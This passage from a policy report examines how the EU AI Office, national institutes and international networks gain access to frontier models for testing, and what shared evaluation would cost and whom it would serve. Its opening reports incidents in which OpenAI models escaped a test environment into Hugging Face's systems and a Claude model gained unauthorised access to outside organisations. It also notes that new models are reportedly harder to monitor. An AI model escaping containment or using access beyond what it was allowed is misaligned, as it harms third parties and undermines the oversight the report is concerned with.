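OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that summer that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the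 companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked as well about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has begun an Article 92 evaluation of any model. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell had urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations followed the requests, which suggests that none was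 under way then.

If the AI Office also finds the latest answers insufficient, it will have grounds for an evaluation. The Office has moved quickly for an EU enforcer, and no national institute could require 30 companies on three continents to answer its questions. But the Office's work so far would not have helped a government that wanted to know in September what Mythos 5.1 could do to its waterworks.

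### How far the Act reaches

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU, including American ones, when they place a model on the EU market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) compares the Act's reach to that of the EU's data protection law. The dispute is over models that a company keeps off the EU market, and over what happens while it is still testing them.

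Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the Act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. If it had, the company would have faced binding obligations. But the EU's guidelines also treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The AI Office could therefore argue that the Act applied if, for example, Anthropic relied on Mythos to run a service it sold to European customers.

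The Office may have had a stronger argument since the summer. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, share the same underlying model and differ in what they block. The Act's duties apply to models, so if Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the underlying model is on the EU market and ask to test it with the extra blocks removed. Anthropic might reply that the two are separate models, or that the Office is entitled only to the version Europeans can buy, and no case has settled the question.

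It is harder to say whether the Act covers the summer incidents, because both took place during tests, and the Act mostly excludes testing before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from its test environment as having been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports these comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to the official, this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

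Scannell's reading fits the text more easily. The exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a model can do damage in Europe without having been offered there. The Commission's reading has some support, because the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although neither company meant to run one. A safer route for the Commission is to ask how providers of models already on sale in Europe assess risks and keep those models secure, and to treat an escape as evidence that a provider does this badly. That would let it investigate much of what went wrong over the summer without winning the argument about testing, but it would not give the AI Office access to a model before release.

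These disputes matter little for models that developers publish for download, since anybody can test those. In June, CEPS estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by about six months, so an institute that Anthropic turns away might be able to study similar abilities in an open model half a year later, when attackers can download it too.

### The access Blueprint

In its July plan, the Commission also promises a European Blueprint for structured access, which developers grant in stages and to selected users. The Commission complains that developers, most of them outside Europe, decide who gets their strongest cyber models without explaining their criteria. The Blueprint is to propose criteria for different kinds of user, such as national authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers, and security conditions for them to meet. It should also encourage developers to tell the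 EU early about planned access programmes.

The Blueprint will be guidance and "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so a developer could still refuse ENISA access. It might shorten the next negotiation, because in June the EU had to work out its own safeguards after Anthropic had made its offer. The plan also calls for contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. These could not stop another order like the one of 12 June, but they could prepare European users for it.

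The Commission set itself a deadline of the end of 2026. There was no sign of the Blueprint by early December.

### Law, trust and American consent

The case for trust looked strongest in April, when the UK AISI had results on Mythos Preview and the AI Office could not get the model. It looked weaker in September, when the UK AISI could not test the same developer's Mythos 5.1 before release. All of this evidence comes from one institute that has been working for three years. Germany's institute had been open for ten days when ENISA's access became public. BSI's experience in the spring suggests that a capable agency can talk to a developer for some time without getting to test anything.

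The AI Office's legal powers have so far produced answers to questions, but no known test of a model. They may have helped ENISA indirectly, since Anthropic knew they were coming when it made its offer two months before they began. The Commission has not said whether that pressure was decisive, and OpenAI's offer suggests that competition between developers can have a similar effect. Most of the events in this record took place before the powers began on 2 August, so they are poor evidence that the powers do not work.

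In ordinary times the developer seems to have decided who could test its models, though the US government could overrule it. The US government is the only party shown to have shut everyone else out, which it did in a single day. But its consent does not explain every decision about access. ENISA received OpenAI's models without any reported American objection, and nobody has shown that Washington was behind the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1.

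That conclusion rests on evidence from two companies, mainly from one. A refusal since August would be better evidence about the law, and Mythos 5.1 may lead to one. If the AI Office asked for the model behind Fable 5.1 and Anthropic refused, the Commission would have to decide whether to impose a fine, and the courts might have to decide whether the Act entitles the Office to a version that no European can buy.

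## Cost, staff and what smaller states receive

The AI Office has stronger legal powers over frontier models than any national institute. But its technical team is much smaller than the British institute's, and access to a model is of little use without enough people to test it.

### The AI Office and the British institute compared

Published staff figures for the Office's safety unit differ slightly. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026)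 cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. The figure of 36 may reflect vacancies or a narrower count.

The AI Security Institute in London reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. It has 66 million pounds a year, roughly 75 million euros, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over 1.5 billion pounds. Some of its researchers work on making models safer rather than testing them. But the AI Office's safety unit in Brussels has duties that the British institute does not, because the Office must read providers' reports and prepare cases that can hold up in court. In August the Office sent questions to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person per company.

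On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain reached a similar conclusion and, as Christoph reports, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the comparison is rough because other units also handle some of the rules for models.

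The Commission is hiring more staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 40 planned contract posts, advertised for two of the Office's units. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions 38 additional people. Both numbers probably describe the same expansion, which had not visibly changed the New York Times figure by late September.

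A larger budget will not necessarily fill these posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute in 2025. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has advised both the EU and the UK, told Axios in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that Britain had also lost officials to OpenAI, several times with two weeks' notice or less. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 percent since 2023.

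Proposed budgets for the German institute range from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year, roughly matching Britain's. If Germany spends that money in the next year or two, it will probably recruit some of the people the AI Office needs. In the longer run, though, an institute in Berlin that pays well might keep researchers in Europe who would otherwise leave for California, and might train new ones.

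### What a shared institute would save

The cost of an institute matters most to small states. As an illustration, suppose a capable institute costs 60 million euros a year, the lower of the German proposals. If all 27 EU members built one, together they would spend 1.62 billion euros a year. If they instead shared one institute of that size and split the cost by economic output, a state with 1 percent of EU output would pay 600,000 euros a year.

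A third arrangement adds a small team in every capital to interpret the shared institute's results. The table is based on an assumed ten people per team, at 150,000 euros per person including overheads.

| Arrangement | Total per year | State with 1% of EU output | State with 25% of EU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 full institutes | €1,620m | €60m | €60m |
| One shared institute | €60m | €0.6m | €15m |
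| One shared institute and 27 small teams | €100.5m | €2.1m | €16.5m |

A full institute of its own costs the small state a hundred times as much as a share in a common one. For a state with a quarter of the output, roughly Germany's position, it costs four times as much. A German minister can reasonably decide that independence is worth an extra 45 million euros a year, but the same case would be hard to make in Latvia.

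The calculation exaggerates the savings, because nobody has proposed 27 institutes on the British scale, and most governments that want some capacity would build a smaller one. A shared institute serving 27 governments would also need more than 60 million euros, since it would have to answer many more questions. But even at five times that budget, the state with 1 percent of output would pay only 3 million euros.

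The calculation also leaves out the value of a second or third institute. If a single team misjudges a model, all 27 governments receive the same wrong assessment, and none has the means to notice. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may also answer it in Estonian, and a central team may have no one who can write the request convincingly or judge the reply. Some tests need secret information, such as the layout of a country's power grid, which its government would be reluctant to send to Brussels.

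A small state also needs its own staff to interpret results. If the shared institute reports that a new model can break into a common type of pump controller in one attempt out of ten, somebody in Riga or Lisbon has to know whether the test had realistic defences, which local waterworks use that controller, and how soon they can replace it. The ten-person teams in the table would do this work. At 1.5 million euros, each team would be the larger part of a small state's bill.

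Some states may struggle to hire even ten people who can read a cyber evaluation. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point under the AI Act, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The deadline was August 2025. Political delay may explain part of this, but naming a contact point is much easier than hiring those specialists.

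### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The European Commission already plans something close to a shared institute. In its July action plan, the Commission says that most of the leading external evaluators that test models before release are based outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of that expertise within its borders. It will therefore launch a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models" in 2027. The new body must cover cybersecurity, and the plan also mentions biotechnology.

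The body would work as a third-party evaluator under the Code of Practice, so a developer could choose it instead of an American or British organisation. It would also send early warnings of risks it found, but it would not certify that a model complies with the law. It is separate from the platform on which ENISA will let operators try out models for cyber defence.

The new body could solve part of the AI Office's staffing problem by hiring testers outside the Office's safety unit. It would do less to improve access, because developers could still choose a familiar partner in London or Berkeley. The Commission also intends to propose criteria for evaluators under the code. These might make some existing evaluators less attractive, but only if the criteria are strict and developers follow them.

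The plan also says that the new capacity will build on "emerging AI evaluation know-how in the Member States", so the Commission's design for pooled evaluation assumes that people in the member states are already learning to evaluate models. Germany and France have institutes that could supply people and methods, or perhaps bid to run part of the work. The European body would have much less expertise to draw on if every government waited for it.

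A small member state should ask now who will receive the reports. An early warning that a model is dangerous will help less than the full results, which a national team could apply to its own systems. The 27 member states may also compete to host a European institute, as Saarland and Bavaria did for Germany's national institute. Saarland offered to pay the institute's rent for a time.

### What states outside the EU can get from others

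Norway, Kenya and Malaysia have no vote on the AI Office's Board and no right to its findings. They may still benefit if a developer fixes a model for the European market and sells the same version everywhere. But they cannot ask the Office to investigate their concerns, and they have to find test results elsewhere.

A smaller state can get evaluation knowledge most cheaply from a friendly country's institute. Britain and Norway signed a statement on 12 November 2026 under which the UK AISI and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI centre, will share good practice in testing and knowledge about what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it creates no legal rights or obligations and depends on available resources. Norway can therefore learn from a good institute but cannot insist on seeing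 a particular result.

A country that relies on a partner's test results can also lose them. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that the American government's testing centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing reports. Any country that based its advice on those reports now has to do without them. Britain has been a steadier partner, but it can share results only for models it has been able to test, and in September it could not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

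Membership of the international network of institutes is more formal. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, when the network completed its first best-practice guidance.

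The members have also tested models together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, institutes gave two openly downloadable models the same kinds of harmful request in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the automated graders' verdicts. A later exercise tested AI agents. This work suits smaller members because a team in Nairobi can contribute language skills that a team in London lacks. But anyone could download the two models, so the exercise did not show that membership helps a country get access to a model before release.

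The network is also a poor substitute for a right to see test results. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) explain in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* why members might withhold their results. A developer may be less willing to let one institute test a model if it knows that nine others will read the report. Results on cyberattacks can also include national security information, which governments share only with close allies. Adan and colleagues see far less difficulty in sharing software, definitions and advice on how to set up an institute. These help a country that intends to do its own testing, but a government without testers cannot use them to find out whether a newly released model is dangerous.

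### Building something at home or in the region

A small country can do some testing with a modest team. The British institute publishes much of its testing software for free, and anyone can run it on models that developers release for download. Ten people in Oslo could check how such a model behaves in Norwegian, or whether a supplier's claims about a hospital chatbot are true. They could also know enough to question British findings. However, developers are unlikely to send them unreleased models.

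Neighbours could combine such teams. Adan and colleagues think it might be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join the network, and suggest that regional institutes could represent many of them. If the eight Nordic and Baltic states shared an institute costing 60 million euros, each would pay 7.5 million on average. They already cooperate on digital policy, and Norway will make frontier model safety its main priority when it chairs that cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). So far this is a ministerial priority, with no plan for a laboratory. Six of the eight are also EU members and might prefer to fund the body planned for 2027.

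ASEAN leaders agreed at their October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur to set up an AI safety network, which is meant to connect national efforts rather than replace them with a joint testing centre. Singapore has had an institute since 2024, based at Nanyang Technological University, and is the only ASEAN state in the international network. The regional network will help Singapore's neighbours most if Singapore is willing to test models for them or train their staff. If the network only arranges meetings, Malaysia will be in much the same position as before.

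India is large enough to build an institute on the British scale but has chosen a looser structure. Its government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with a central hub that shares out work among universities and other research partners. Projects under the same national programme have worked on detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. This work suits a country with many languages and social groups that foreign testers know little about. But it does not give India a team that can examine a new frontier model for cyber or biological risks in the weeks before its release, and India is not among the ten members of the international network. Developers do care about the Indian market, so India could probably bargain for access if it built such a team.

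### Larger clubs and their conditions

Some governments favour bodies with many more members. The Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They want countries in every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification, which the UN's scientific panel cannot do because it only assesses published research. But the signatories pledge no money and do not say who would provide evaluations in the meantime.

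China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which started in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 member countries. The Next Web describes its plans as short on specifics, so a government that joins for help with testing would be relying on a promise. It would also have to consider who did the testing, since Chinese companies make many of the models that poorer countries use.

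Joining may put a country at odds with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported in August. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The apparent target was the China-led WAICO, and Kazakhstan had joined both groups. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but Brookings notes that its wording could also cover joint projects among middle powers that have nothing to do with China.

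### Enough capacity, and compatible standards

Brookings nevertheless advises middle powers to build such projects. It argues that they cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not try to be self-sufficient, but that they need enough capacity and choice to keep dependence on others from becoming subordination. It recommends pooling whatever requires scale, including testing, computing facilities and large training runs, while each country keeps control over how it applies AI and in which languages.

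Most of the Brookings argument concerns industrial AI and robots, so it is only indirect evidence about testing institutes, but it fits them rather well. Countries can most easily share the expensive part, a team that can test a frontier model thoroughly, while the local part is cheaper and harder to share. Brookings puts the cost of its whole programme at several hundred billion dollars, and even a generously funded testing institute would cost very little by comparison. Disagreement over who controls a joint institute is therefore more likely to stop it than a lack of money.

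Brookings proposes giving countries rights to shared facilities in proportion to what they contribute, which could be money, data, technology or access to their markets. A large majority could approve major spending, so no single member could block it. If a joint testing institute adopted these rules, Kenya could earn a place by contributing language specialists instead of money. The rules would still leave out countries with little to contribute, which are the ones that most need other countries' results. To serve them, the institute would have to give them some of its findings for free.

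The opposite worry is that too many countries will set up their own institutes. In an August article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Marta Granados Hernández, a Google-sponsored policy fellow, warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies will face overlapping and confusing tests. Granados Hernández notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all founded institutes since the network began, and concludes that London is for now the best place for an independent review.

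The danger is real where a test decides whether a company may sell its product. Most national institutes have no such power, and a developer can decline a request that duplicates work already done. Using different tests has some value, because the questions in a well-known test may have been in a model's training data. The harm comes when two institutes reach opposite verdicts on the same model and nobody can tell whether the model, the settings or the scoring caused the difference. Common reporting rules would help, and the network's new guidance is a start. Relying on the British institute alone would avoid conflicting verdicts, but even Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA he doubted that any single evaluator could set standards for the world.
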